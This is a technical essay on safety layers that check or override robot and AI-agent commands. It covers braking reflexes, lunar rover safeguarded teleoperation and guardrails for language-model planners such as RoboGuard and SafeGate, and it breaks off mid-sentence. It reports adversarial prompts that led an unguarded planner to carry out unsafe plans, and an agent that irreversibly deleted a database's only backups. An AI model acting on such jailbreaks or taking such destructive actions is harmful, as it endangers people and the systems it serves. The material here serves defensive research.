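A mobile robot can hit something whichever service it is running, and the layer that prevents this can be much simpler than a formal model of the robot's software. It needs the distance to the nearest object, the robot's speed, and control of the brakes.

### From range sensor to motor

The simplest version uses a range sensor to stop the wheels when something comes too close. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a reflex like this the lowest layer of his robots in the mid-1980s. Sonar sensors measured the distance to objects around the robot. One small program halted the robot if something was straight ahead. Another treated every object as a force pushing the robot away, added up the forces, and turned the robot and drove it away when the total was large enough. The layer had no map or goals, and it ran independently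 of the layers above it.

But Brooks let higher layers replace the outputs of lower ones, so a wandering behaviour, for example, could take over the steering from the fleeing behaviour. That makes it easy to add behaviours, but a badly designed higher layer can switch the reflex off. A safety layer needs the opposite priority, with the reflex overriding the layers above it.

In guarded motion, the planner or driver may command any movement, but the robot overrides the command and slows down or stops when its sensors detect something too near. The program usually runs on the robot's motor controller or on a small processor nearby. It can't wait for the planner, because a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 m between paths if the planner produces a new one every 1.5 seconds. At that speed, a reflex that runs 20 times a second checks for obstacles every 7.5 cm.

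A fixed stopping distance suits only one speed, so many robots limit their speed instead. A robot that brakes at a constant rate $a$ may travel no faster than

$$v \le \sqrt{2as},$$

where $s$ is the clear distance along its path. This ignores the reaction delay, which lowers the limit as in the earlier wall example.

Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun built this limit into their dynamic window approach of 1997. Each pair of a forward speed and a turning rate carries the robot along a circular arc. The program considers only the pairs that the motors can reach in the next moment, and it discards those from which the robot could not stop before the first obstacle on the arc. From the remaining, admissible velocities, it picks the one that best combines progress, clearance and speed. Suppose the brakes deliver 2 m/s² and a pillar stands 1 m straight ahead. The robot may drive straight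 at up to 2 m/s, or at up to 4 m/s along a curve that passes the pillar and stays clear for 4 m. The program can therefore avoid the pillar without braking, which a plain reflex cannot do.

The researchers' robot Rhino drove at up to 95 cm/s among people. The formula assumes, however, that the obstacles stand still.

### Laser scanners on industrial robots

Robots that carry goods in factories and warehouses use the same reflex in certified hardware. A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane a little above the floor. Engineers program it with protective fields, areas around the robot that must stay empty. If anything enters the active field, the scanner switches off its output signals and the robot brakes. These signals go straight to the safety circuit, so the scanner can stop the robot even if the navigation computer has crashed.

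ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers these robots. It requires their person-detection function to reach performance level d, which means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. At the higher of those rates, a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would have one such failure about every six weeks. A failure injures someone only if a person gets in the robot's way before the scanner's self-tests or a worker finds the fault.

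The protective field has to grow with speed. If the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² after a total reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the field must reach 1.05 m ahead at 1.5 m/s but only 0.18 m at 0.5 m/s. The scanner therefore switches between stored fields as the robot speeds up or slows down. If the planner has no information about these fields, it may accelerate the robot beside a shelf, and the longer field may then touch the shelf and stop the robot even though its path was clear.

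The 1.05 m field is also too short if people move. If someone walked towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the two would meet about a third of a second after the person entered the field, with the robot still travelling at about 1.3 m/s. To stop before contact, the robot needs a field of about 3 m, which includes the 1.9 m the person walks while it stops. A field that long would cause frequent stops in a busy aisle, so robots often have to drive slowly near people.

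### Why a lunar rover needs the layer on board

A worker can walk over and restart an industrial robot that stops unnecessarily, but a lunar rover has no one nearby, and its driver may be on Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, and relays and processing add more delay. With a four-second round trip, a rover moving at 1 m/s travels 4 m between when its camera records a rock and when the driver's brake command arrives. Software on Earth cannot eliminate this delay, so the collision-prevention system has to be on the rover.

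In the 1990s, the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed safeguarded teleoperation, in which a person drives remotely and on-board software overrides dangerous commands. The institute tested it on the Ratler, a four-wheeled prototype from Sandia National Laboratories.

A rover could also drive itself, but Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues (1995) wanted to keep a human driver. *Mixed-Mode Control of Navigation for a Lunar Rover* explains that people usually judge routes well but get tired and disoriented when they drive with a delay. Autonomous systems can navigate safely but tend to be short-sighted. A rover that avoids each rock in turn may follow a clear path into a dead end that a person would have recognised from the first picture. The system therefore lets the driver choose the general direction and gives the rover authority over the next few metres.

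### How the rover scores steering arcs

The rover measures the terrain with stereo vision. Two cameras a fixed distance apart see the same rock at slightly different positions in their images, and the difference, called the disparity, gives the rock's distance. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an error of $\delta$ pixels in the disparity produces a range error of about

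$$\frac{z^2\,\delta}{fB}$$

at distance $z$. With cameras 20 cm apart, a focal length of 600 pixels and an error of a quarter of a pixel, the error is under 1 cm at 2 m and 7.5 cm at 6 m. The map is therefore reliable only near the rover, which limits how far ahead the software can judge a path.

According to Simmons and colleagues, the rover combines these range maps with a detailed model of the vehicle to evaluate how easily it could travel along various arcs, each corresponding to one steering angle. In principle, the software places the model at successive points along each arc and works out how the wheels would rest on the ground. If the left wheels would stand 30 cm higher than the right ones and the wheels are a metre apart, the rover would lean by about 17 degrees. The software can also check whether a rock would touch the belly between the wheels. It gives smooth arcs high scores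 and bumpy ones low scores, and it vetoes any arc that would tip or trap the rover.

A component called an arbiter then combines the scores with the driver's recommendation and sends a steering angle and a speed to the motors.

### A driver's arc vetoed

In this invented example, a driver wants to go straight ahead. The driver's interface scores that arc 1.0 and its neighbours lower, so that the arbiter can favour an arc close to the requested one. A rock blocks the straight arc and the one just to its right. The arbiter weights the driver's vote at 0.6 and the map's score at 0.4.

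| Arc | Driver's vote | Map score | Weighted total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Slight left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.56 | Yes, and chosen |
| Straight | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | Vetoed |
| Slight right | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | Vetoed |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Sharp right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | Yes |

The straight arc has the highest total, even though the map gives it zero, so an arbiter that only added up votes would steer the rover into the rock. The veto removes the arc before the comparison, and the rover steers slightly left. The arbiter must also reduce the speed the driver commands if the rover could not stop within the clear part of the chosen arc.

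No vote from the driver can restore a vetoed arc. For example, if a hostile driver gives 1.0 to the straight arc and nothing to the others, the two leftmost arcs tie at 0.36, and the rover takes one of them.

A driver who keeps commanding the straight arc gains little from persistence, unlike the planner that kept proposing actions to a statistical checker. The stereo map changes from cycle to cycle, so a noisy map may occasionally miss the rock and let the arc through. But each command lasts only until the next cycle, when the rover has moved a few centimetres, the new map shows the rock again, and the veto returns. A single lapse does no harm as long as the rover still has room to stop. If the cameras miss the rock in every image, however, the safety layer never vetoes the arc.

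If the map rules out every arc, the rover has to stop. It may be able to turn on the spot or back out, but if all its sensors face forward, it has no current view of the ground behind it. It can use its older map, which is only as accurate as its estimate of how far it has moved since.

### The field trials

The Carnegie Mellon team first drove the Ratler for more than a kilometre over natural outdoor terrain, with the rover steering itself by its stereo maps. A later 10 km traverse included drivers who deliberately tried to steer the rover into trouble. A long drive tests a safety layer better when the driver is hostile, because a careful driver avoids most rocks without the layer's help.

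The team also improved the rover's dead reckoning, its estimate of position from its own motion, by a factor of two and made the controller 18 times faster. If the rover drives 3 m on a remembered map and misjudges that distance by 10%, a rock may be 30 cm from its mapped position. Halving the error reduces this to 15 cm. At 0.5 m/s, a rover with a control cycle of 1.8 seconds would travel 90 cm between decisions, while a cycle 18 times shorter would reduce that to 5 cm.

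Henriksen and Krotkov (1997), in *Natural Terrain Hazard Detection with a Laser Rangefinder*, describe the next addition, a second sensor that scans a laser line across the ground just in front of the rover. It responds quickly and measures precisely, but it reaches only about a metre ahead. That leaves no room to steer, so it can only command an emergency stop. The software checks the terrain's height profile for steps, ditches, and objects that would hit the rover's underside.

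The software also has to check whether the laser data is reliable. Henriksen's *Laser Ranger based Hazard Detection* (1996) describes a first stage that checks the laser's integrity, corrects level errors, discards unreliable readings and assesses whether enough data remains to judge the terrain. Without that last check, a rover that received no readings could treat the missing data as flat ground.

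The laser system ran at 4 Hz, with zero misses and few false alarms. At that rate, a hazard may go undetected for a quarter of a second until the next scan. If processing takes another quarter of a second and the rover brakes at 1 m/s² on loose ground, a one-metre view is enough for it to stop in time at speeds up to 1 m/s. The zero-miss result is hard to interpret without the number of hazards. If there were 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

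*Field Trials of a Prototype Lunar Rover under Multi-Sensor Safeguarded Teleoperation Control* (Krotkov, Hebert and colleagues, 1997) reports the longest test. Using stereo and laser sensing together, the safeguarding system guided the rover over 43 km of Moon-like terrain with 0.8 failures per kilometre, or about 34 in total.

The headline failure rate does not separate collisions from halts in which the rover needed a person's help. The laser had no misses, which suggests that few failures came from undetected steps or ditches, at least where the laser was running. If most failures were halts, the layer protected the rover well but left it stuck too often, whereas several rollovers would mean the system was far from ready for the Moon. The rate also measures the driver, sensors and software together, so it cannot show how many failures the same drivers would have had without the layer.

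### Drops and overhangs

Geometry makes a hole harder to detect than a rock of similar size. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the ground faces a rock 40 cm high and a ditch 50 cm wide.

| Distance | Angle the rock covers in the camera's view | Angle the ditch covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.3° | 1.4° |
| 10 m | 2.3° | 0.4° |

Doubling the distance roughly halves the angle the rock spans in the camera's view but cuts the ditch's angle to less than a third. At 5 m, the camera sees only the top 15 cm of the ditch's far wall, so the map may show a shallow dip where there is a deep trench. A sensor that looks steeply down at the ground just ahead, as the Ratler's laser did, sees much more of a ditch but leaves the rover very little room to stop.

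A warehouse scanner covers only one horizontal plane. It misses the edge of a loading dock or a descending staircase, which lie below that plane, and a tabletop or the raised forks of a parked forklift, which lie above it. In each case the scanner detects nothing and the robot drives on. ISO 3691-4 tests detection with a cylinder 20 cm across lying on the floor, which represents a lying person, and an upright cylinder 7 cm across, which represents a standing leg. Passing that test doesn't show that the scanner can detect tabletops or stairs.

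Stereo maps can include overhangs, but many store only one height for each patch of ground. These maps can only show a table as a solid block, which stops the robot from driving under it even when the robot would fit, or as clear floor, which lets a tall robot hit the edge. Engineers can add a downward-facing sensor for drops and a tilted camera for overhangs, or keep the robot out of areas that have either.

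### Being overridden

Delay makes an override hard to interpret. A driver who steers straight and sees the rover turn left four seconds later may suspect a veto, a slipping wheel or a faulty joystick. If the driver corrects to the right, the correction arrives after the rover has passed the rock it turned to avoid, when it would have returned to its course anyway. The rover then swings too far, and the driver has to correct again.

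The interface can prevent some of this by showing the driver which arcs are vetoed, and why, before the driver chooses one. It can also let the driver set a destination a few metres away instead of steering continuously, so that the layer's small detours don't look like ignored commands.

A driver who believes that the safety layer stops needlessly, for example at shadows, will ask for a switch to turn it off. Once the driver has that switch, the layer's guarantee holds only until the driver loses patience and uses it. Some override is still needed, because a rover that stops permanently in front of a false obstacle cannot complete its mission. A limited version would let the driver approve one particular arc at crawling speed while the laser's emergency stop stays active.

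Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away* reports that crews in simulations found riding in a remotely driven rover "scary", so lunar rovers will probably be empty when driven from Earth.

### Driving with a delay in 2026

*Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes NASA tests of how people cope with the delay when nothing on board protects the rover. The simulated rover had one mast camera and a top speed of 12 km/h, and it drove at the lunar south pole with the sun barely above the horizon. Eight operators with engineering backgrounds drove six short routes, first without delay and then with a four-second round trip, after about 15 minutes of practice for each condition. Two other tests used delays of six and eight seconds, with two operators who each practised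 for about three hours per delay.

| Round-trip delay | Average speed, including stops | Distance covered in one delay | Time to drive 6 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.24 km/h | – | 1 h 51 min |
| 4 s | 2.56 km/h | 2.8 m | 2 h 21 min |
| 6 s | 2.03 km/h | 3.4 m | 2 h 57 min |
| 8 s | 1.76 km/h | 3.9 m | 3 h 25 min |

The drivers slowed down mostly by stopping. With the four-second delay, their speed while moving fell only from 3.80 to 3.55 km/h, which was not statistically significant, but they braked 3,873 times instead of 453. Five of the eight adopted a stop-and-go strategy, driving a short way, then stopping to look again. The drivers' average workload score rose from 54 to 68 out of 100.

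This caution seems to have partly worked. The drivers hit 53 rocks large enough to cause immediate severe damage over about 15 km with the delay, and 49 over about 16 km without it, so the delay slowed them more than it increased collisions. But even without the delay, they hit about three such rocks per kilometre, which would destroy a real rover. The drivers had very little practice and a single camera view with deep shadows. A layer that stopped the rover before large rocks would have helped in both conditions.

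The tests with longer delays used different routes, so their speeds are only roughly comparable with the others. In one run the simulated rover flipped over in a crater, and in another it got stuck on a crater rim, where people playing astronauts had to help the driver. The astronauts, who had no signal delay when standing next to the rover, also used an emergency brake to keep it away from rocks and equipment. The test team counted two uses of the brake with a six-second delay and 13 with an eight-second delay.

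Litaker and colleagues left out hazard detection by the rover, though they expected the flight vehicle to have it. A NASA project had already built a version. *Tele-Operated Lunar Rover Navigation Using Lidar* describes a stand-alone package of lidar, software and driver's interface, which the team installed on two rovers and drove for several kilometres around rocks, slopes and simulated craters. The rovers averaged 0.15 to 0.25 m/s (0.5 to 0.9 km/h), at most about half the speed of the unprotected drivers with the longest delay, so 6 km would take 6.7 to 11.1 hours.

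NASA reports in a progress update that operators on Earth will drive two rovers now under construction, Astrolab's CLV-1 and Lunar Outpost's Pegasus, up to six kilometres a day, and that both companies plan to deliver flight-ready vehicles at the end of 2027. Even the slow lidar system could cover that distance in a day if light and communications last long enough.

Faster driving leaves a human much less room to react. CLV-1 can exceed 6 mph on level ground, according to NASA's contract announcement of May 2026, so it could travel more than 10 m in a four-second delay. Lunar Outpost planned to drive Eagle, the larger rover from which Pegasus is derived, remotely at 15 mph, according to Jalopnik. At that speed, Eagle would travel about 27 m in the same delay, far beyond the one-metre view of the Ratler's laser. An on-board safety layer for such speeds would need sensors that detect rocks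 and ditches tens of metres away.

It is unclear how much protection the new rovers will have. NASA asked both companies for a simpler design than the one it wanted in 2024, according to Spaceflight Now's *Next-gen astronaut Moon rovers aim for deployment ahead of Artemis 4 crew* (2026), and the agency's progress update does not mention on-board hazard detection.

The rovers' first job for each crew will be to pick up the astronauts. According to Spaceflight Now, they will wait about 2 km from the landing site, so that the lander's exhaust does not blast them with debris, and then drive in. Each rover is to cover about 400 km without a crew over its lifetime. At the Ratler's rate of 0.8 failures per kilometre, it would fail about 320 times over that distance, and only about one in five 2 km pickup drives would be free of failures. If the rover halted on the way, the astronauts would have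 to walk to it, and if it rolled over, they would lose it.

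## Checking a language model's plans before a robot acts on them

The Ratler's software could veto a steering arc because a rock appeared in its terrain map. When the planner is a language model, a map doesn't show some of the dangers. A mug of tea takes up the same space whether it is cold or scalding, so a collision check would not stop a robot from handing a scalding one to a blind resident. Whether the action is safe depends on what the object is, who is nearby and what they can do for themselves.

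Such planners often choose from a list of functions, such as "go to this place" or "inspect this object". A plan is then a sequence of function calls, which software can check much as R2C checks requests. The rules for these checks are harder to write. LAAS engineers wrote R2C's rules in advance for a fixed set of services, and a barrier filter needs a function of measured quantities. "Do not harm anyone" is neither a rule about specific services nor a function of measured quantities, so something has to turn it into conditions about a particular room and the people in it. Those conditions change when someone walks in.

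### How RoboGuard derives and enforces rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, in which a second language model writes the rules and conventional software enforces them.

Before the robot starts, engineers supply a few safety rules in plain language and a description of each function that the planner can call. While the robot drives, its mapping software maintains a graph of the scene. Each node is either a place the robot can reach or an object, and people count as objects. The links show which places connect to each other and which places the robot can reach each object from.

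The second model reads the rules, the function descriptions and the graph. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule. It works through the rules one at a time and writes what each means in this scene as a formula in temporal logic. The formulas refer only to calls that the robot can actually make, such as going to a particular place on the graph. RoboGuard then requires all of them at once:

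$$\varphi_{safe} = \varphi^{(1)} \land \varphi^{(2)} \land \dots \land \varphi^{(n)}.$$

The remaining steps use no language model. Software translates the planner's calls into the same vocabulary and converts $\varphi_{safe}$ into an automaton, a small state machine that takes one step for each call in the plan. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard returns the safety formula in place of the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the planner's proposal as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm keeps either the whole plan or none of it.

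### One instruction, from rule to motor

Suppose a nurse tells a care robot to take a mug of tea to Room 12 and then fetch an empty mug from Room 15. This invented example borrows its setting from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The scene graph lists the tea as hot, its lid as off, the resident of Room 12 as blind and Room 15 as closed for a medical procedure. From general rules about harm and privacy, the rule-writing model produces

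$$\mathbf{G}\,\lnot\text{enter}(\text{Room 15}) \;\land\; \bigl(\lnot\text{hand over}(\text{tea})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{close}(\text{lid})\bigr).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always". $\mathbf{W}$ means that the condition on its left must hold until the one on its right comes true, or forever if the right one never does. So the robot must stay out of Room 15 and must not hand over the tea before closing the lid.

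| Planner's call | State of the automaton afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pick up the tea | Lid open, no rule broken |
| Go to Room 12 | Lid open, no rule broken |
| Hand over the tea | Rule broken |

The automaton never leaves the "rule broken" state, so no later call can make the plan pass. If the planner closes the lid first, the handover passes, but the trip to Room 15 still fails. A plan that closes the lid, delivers the tea and leaves the empty mug for later passes the whole check.

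The formula contains no speeds. "Go to Room 12" is one symbol, however fast the robot drives, so a low-level layer has to limit the motion. Suppose a resident $d = 2$ m away walks towards the robot at $w = 1$ m/s. The robot brakes at only $a = 1$ m/s², to avoid spilling the tea, after a delay of $\tau = 0.2$ seconds. It can stop before they meet if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right) \le d,$$

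which allows a speed of up to 1.04 m/s. If the navigation software asks for 1.2 m/s, the filter sends 1.04. At a distance of one metre, the limit is 0.54 m/s. These limits hold even if neither language model took account of the resident, as long as the robot's sensors detect her.

### What RoboGuard's tests measured

Ravichandran and colleagues placed RoboGuard beneath a planner that ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They wrote 70 adversarial prompts, ten wordings for each of seven harmful behaviours, and ran each in three kinds of simulated environment with randomised contents, for 210 runs per test setting. Without the guard, the planner carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of runs. With it, the rate fell below 2.5%, except in the hardest setting, where it was 5.2%. The planner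 completed all ten safe tasks with or without the guard.

The 92.3% is a worst-case figure. Without adversarial wording, the planner refused almost 99% of the same requests on its own. The tests therefore show how well the guard resists someone trying to cause harm, but they provide little evidence about the planner's own mistakes, which are probably more common in a care home.

On a real wheeled robot, the unguarded planner carried out all 35 adversarial requests, and the planner guarded by RoboGuard carried out none. With so few runs, the guarded planner's true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. In one run, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had mapped a person, RoboGuard wrote a new rule that kept the robot away from them.

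The remaining failures occurred because the rule-writing model sometimes missed rules that involved a sequence of events or a subtle fact about an object. In one set of environments, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%. Making its output more random as well raised the rate to 25.7%.

### Deciding whether to plan at all

A guard of this kind misses any hazard its rules omit. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* that some commands should never reach a planner, and their system, SafeGate, examines the command before planning.

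SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in the available information about the person. At each level, the model checks for physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and actions that leave a danger behind. It also lists missing information. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template containing the conditions that prevent it. Under fixed rules, it rejects a command if a severe hazard has no remedy, defers to a person if a critical fact is missing or no template fits, and otherwise authorises the command.

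An authorised command receives a contract with three kinds of condition. In the tea example, an invariant would keep the robot out of Room 15 throughout, a guard would require the lid to be closed before the handover, and an abort condition would stop the robot if the lid came off. Z3, the solver that also checks barrier certificates, tests each step of the plan against the contract. The planner may revise a failed plan a limited number of times. As with R2C, resubmitting a refused plan unchanged does not get it accepted.

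A monitor checks the contract before and after each action and halts the robot at any violation. The planner cannot lift the halt. Obi and colleagues do not show that halting is always safe. Halting does little harm in a corridor but may cause an accident while a blind resident is reaching for hot tea.

They compared SafeGate with RoboGuard, with another rule-based guard called SELP, and with GPT-4o under a safety prompt.

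| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 of 100 | 92.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 of 100 | 51.8% | 91.3% |
| SELP | 26 of 100 | 85.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 of 100 | 74.7% | Cannot defer |

RoboGuard's 39% is consistent with its own results, because this benchmark includes many hazards that RoboGuard's three rules don't cover. SafeGate is weak on ambiguous commands, shown in the last column. The benchmark defines these as commands where the right response is to ask for more information, and SafeGate asked in little more than a quarter of cases.

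The same researchers wrote the benchmark and the first set of templates, which may favour their system. The benchmark tested only the decision, not the solver or the monitor. SafeGate blocked every task in a further 30 simulated scenarios, but all the tasks were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored the same. The trials on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

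Monitoring during execution matters because the scene can change after a plan passes its checks. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated this in 1,000 randomised trials in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Several designs blocked unauthorised actions equally well before execution. When conditions drifted during a run, their monitor detected 61.3% of violations and cut the share of cases in which unsafe execution continued from 100% to 22.2%. A design modelled on RoboGuard detected none. That comparison seems unfair because RoboGuard itself rewrote its rules during a run when the robot met a person.

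### Starting from rules that people have already written

Laboratories already have safety manuals, so the rules for a laboratory robot's guard can come from them. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn each written rule into six fields: the type of hazard, the substances, the condition to check, the actions the rule applies to, its severity and the response. For example, the model turns a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) into a rule that covers pouring, transferring and mixing. A compiler turns the rule into a monitor, which blocks the robot from pouring one substance into a container that holds the other. The compiler rejects any rule that does not fit its library of checks.

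The main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from runs with monitors in place, so the drop does not measure the effect of adding a guard. The first set of runs used rules from the language model before training, and the second used rules from the finished system.

In a test with 70 unsafe scenarios, monitors that used LabGuard's translations caught 41, while monitors that used rules labelled by people caught 54. Translation errors account for the difference of 13. Neither set of monitors caught the remaining 16, because the library had no suitable check, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. LabGuard reproduced the exact condition for only 23% of rules from unfamiliar sources. The monitors often triggered the right check anyway, because LabGuard was better at identifying which actions a rule applies to. All of these results come from simulation.

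### Linking the layers with contracts

In their care-home paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Before the robot looks around, a user layer can check that the nurse is allowed to give the order and that the plan follows policy. Once the robot observes its surroundings, an operational layer can check whether it is allowed to act there, and can also lower its speed limit in a dim corridor. A functional layer, such as a barrier filter, can control the robot's distance from people only while the robot is moving.

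Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The operational layer assumes what the user layer guarantees, and the functional layer assumes what the operational layer guarantees. Layers also report problems upwards. If someone has rearranged the furniture in a room, for example, the functional layer reports it and the user layer revises the plan.

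If the guarantees hold with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, the chance that all three hold is at least

$$p_U + p_O + p_F - 2,$$

however the failures depend on each other. With 99%, 99.5% and 99.9%, that is 98.4%. The paper also gives a supposedly tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, this bound is wrong. Suppose all three layers fail together in 1% of runs and never fail otherwise. The formula gives 100%, but the true figure is 99%, because it leaves out the overlap of all three failures. Joint failure is a realistic case when one language model serves several layers.

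The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows these probabilities for a real robot. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to estimate, because each step of a language model's run depends on the steps before it. Engineers would also have to estimate them again after replacing the model, so the design loses some of the independence from the planner that makes Simplex attractive.

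### A learned model inside the guarantee

RoboGuard's output provably satisfies $\varphi_{safe}$ whatever the planner proposes. The check is exact, but a language model writes the formula. If that model overlooks the temperature of the tea, a plan that leaves off the lid passes the check, and the resident can burn her hands.

The design still improves on trusting the planner. The rule-writing model has a narrower job, users cannot access it directly, and a person can read its formulas. But in RoboGuard's tests both models ran on GPT-4o, so if one classifies an object as harmless, the other may well do the same. Both also rely on the same scene graph, so if it wrongly lists the tea as cold, neither model has information showing that the tea needs a lid.

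A low-level layer's safety proof does not depend on language. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the barrier function on a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model. The robot then keeps its speed, force and distance within safe limits even if every formula in the layers above is wrong. This protects against much of what makes a robot dangerous, but only against harms that the motion model includes, so a robot could stay within its force limits and still hand someone the wrong medicine.

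The reply also needs a condition that designers could easily miss. In the three-layer proposal, upper layers send speed and force limits down to the functional layer. Those limits must only tighten the fixed ones:

$$v_{max} = \min(v_{fixed}, v_{context}).$$

If a language model could raise the limit because it judged a corridor to be empty, the low-level guarantee would depend on that judgement.

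### Software agents without a safe stop

Language models also act through software, where they run code, move money and reconfigure servers. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about such agents. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a money transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action or have the language model re-examine its choice. Re-examination is the weakest response because the model being supervised still makes the decision.

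AgentSpec rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in ten categories of household task, and added milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules instead, 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

Some harmful changes break no rule that anyone would think to write. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space. The agent finds a backup folder named "active", misreads the name and deletes the database's only current restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so conventional checks allow it.

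Their remedy scores the possible consequences of each change and sends it to a panel of language models before it takes effect. The basic score is

$$R = \max(B \cdot P,\ \gamma I,\ \lambda D),$$

where $B$ is the share of the system affected, $P$ the level of privilege, $I$ the irreversibility and $D$ the sensitivity of the data, each between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are weights. A deletion on one volume might have $B = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, which gives only 0.05. But its irreversibility is 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the score is at least 0.9. An average would have hidden the danger. Missing evidence raises the score further, and a higher score requires stronger approval from a more varied panel.

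As with redundant programs, variety matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. In tests on infrastructure scenarios, the panel reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% with one model to 0.3%, though these figures exclude ambiguous cases. He and Yu prove that no change can bypass the gate, but they say this does not guarantee that every admitted change is safe.

The panel's median delay was 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk. Most database changes can wait that long, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel two to six metres in that time. Refusing a command is also easier in software, because blocking it usually leaves everything as it was.

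The advantage often disappears after a command has run. A robot's designer can calculate a braking distance and prove that a parked robot stays safe, but usually no equation predicts how deleting a file will affect the programs that depend on it. Stopping the agent does not restore the file, and stopping halfway through a database migration may be worse than finishing it. The closest substitute for a safety controller is a tested way to undo changes, such as a snapshot taken before each change and stored where the agent cannot delete it. A completed payment may be impossible to undo, so the check must catch any error before the payment goes through.

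## Keeping the guarantee when sensors, hardware or software fail

A safety layer's proof assumes that its measurements are correct, that its model fits the machine, that the limits stay as the designer set them and that its processor keeps running. Any of these can stop being true while the robot is driving. The layer may then keep calculating correctly from false assumptions, and the fault may go unnoticed until the robot hits something.

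### An obstacle the detector misses

If a safety layer gets obstacle positions from a neural network and the network misses a parked car, the layer calculates that the road is clear and passes every command.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, apply the Simplex idea to perception. Beside the learned detector they run an older, geometric algorithm that groups the points from a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. The algorithm can't tell a car from a skip, but engineers can prove when it will find an obstacle. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition. The algorithm detects any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

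$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

This condition sets a provably safe top speed. For example, if $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$ m, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.8 m high from 30 m away, and one 0.5 m high from 15 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can then stop in time from about 58 km/h for the 0.8 m obstacle and about 39 km/h for the 0.5 m one. The condition does not guarantee detection of obstacles under 20 cm high at any distance.

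If the geometric detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed, the layer brings the car to a full stop. It has no other response, and the car sometimes stops needlessly. The layer has no information about lanes, so a car parked beside the road can trigger it as easily as one in the way.

The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still. It still holds for obstacles moving away, because the car stops before the point where the detector found them. That covers the traffic ahead on a motorway, but not a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

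### Letting the two detectors cooperate

Synergistic Simplex tries to avoid the needless stops by letting the planner correct a rejected command once. The layer sends back the reason for the rejection, such as the position of the missed obstacle, then checks the planner's second command and brakes if that also fails. The proof treats this exchange as instantaneous. In a real car, the designer would have to add the distance travelled during the exchange to the stopping distance. At 16 m/s, the car travels 3.2 m in a fifth of a second.

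The safety layer uses the lane boundaries that the learned side finds. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified information, so Bansal and colleagues work out when using it does no harm. They draw the software as a graph that shows which functions' errors can reach which other functions. The layer may use an output that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. It can't use image preprocessing that feeds the learned detector, because one error there could make both that detector and the layer's own miss an obstacle. It can't use functions that depend on the learned detector's results, because they would create a loop that the analysis can't handle.

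Lane detection passes because, the researchers argue, a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, so the safety layer can rely on it as it relies on the brakes. This argument is reasonable when only the obstacle detector fails, but the dependence on lane detection means somewhat less protection when both fail. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident by itself, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle causes one without a safety layer, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the layer.

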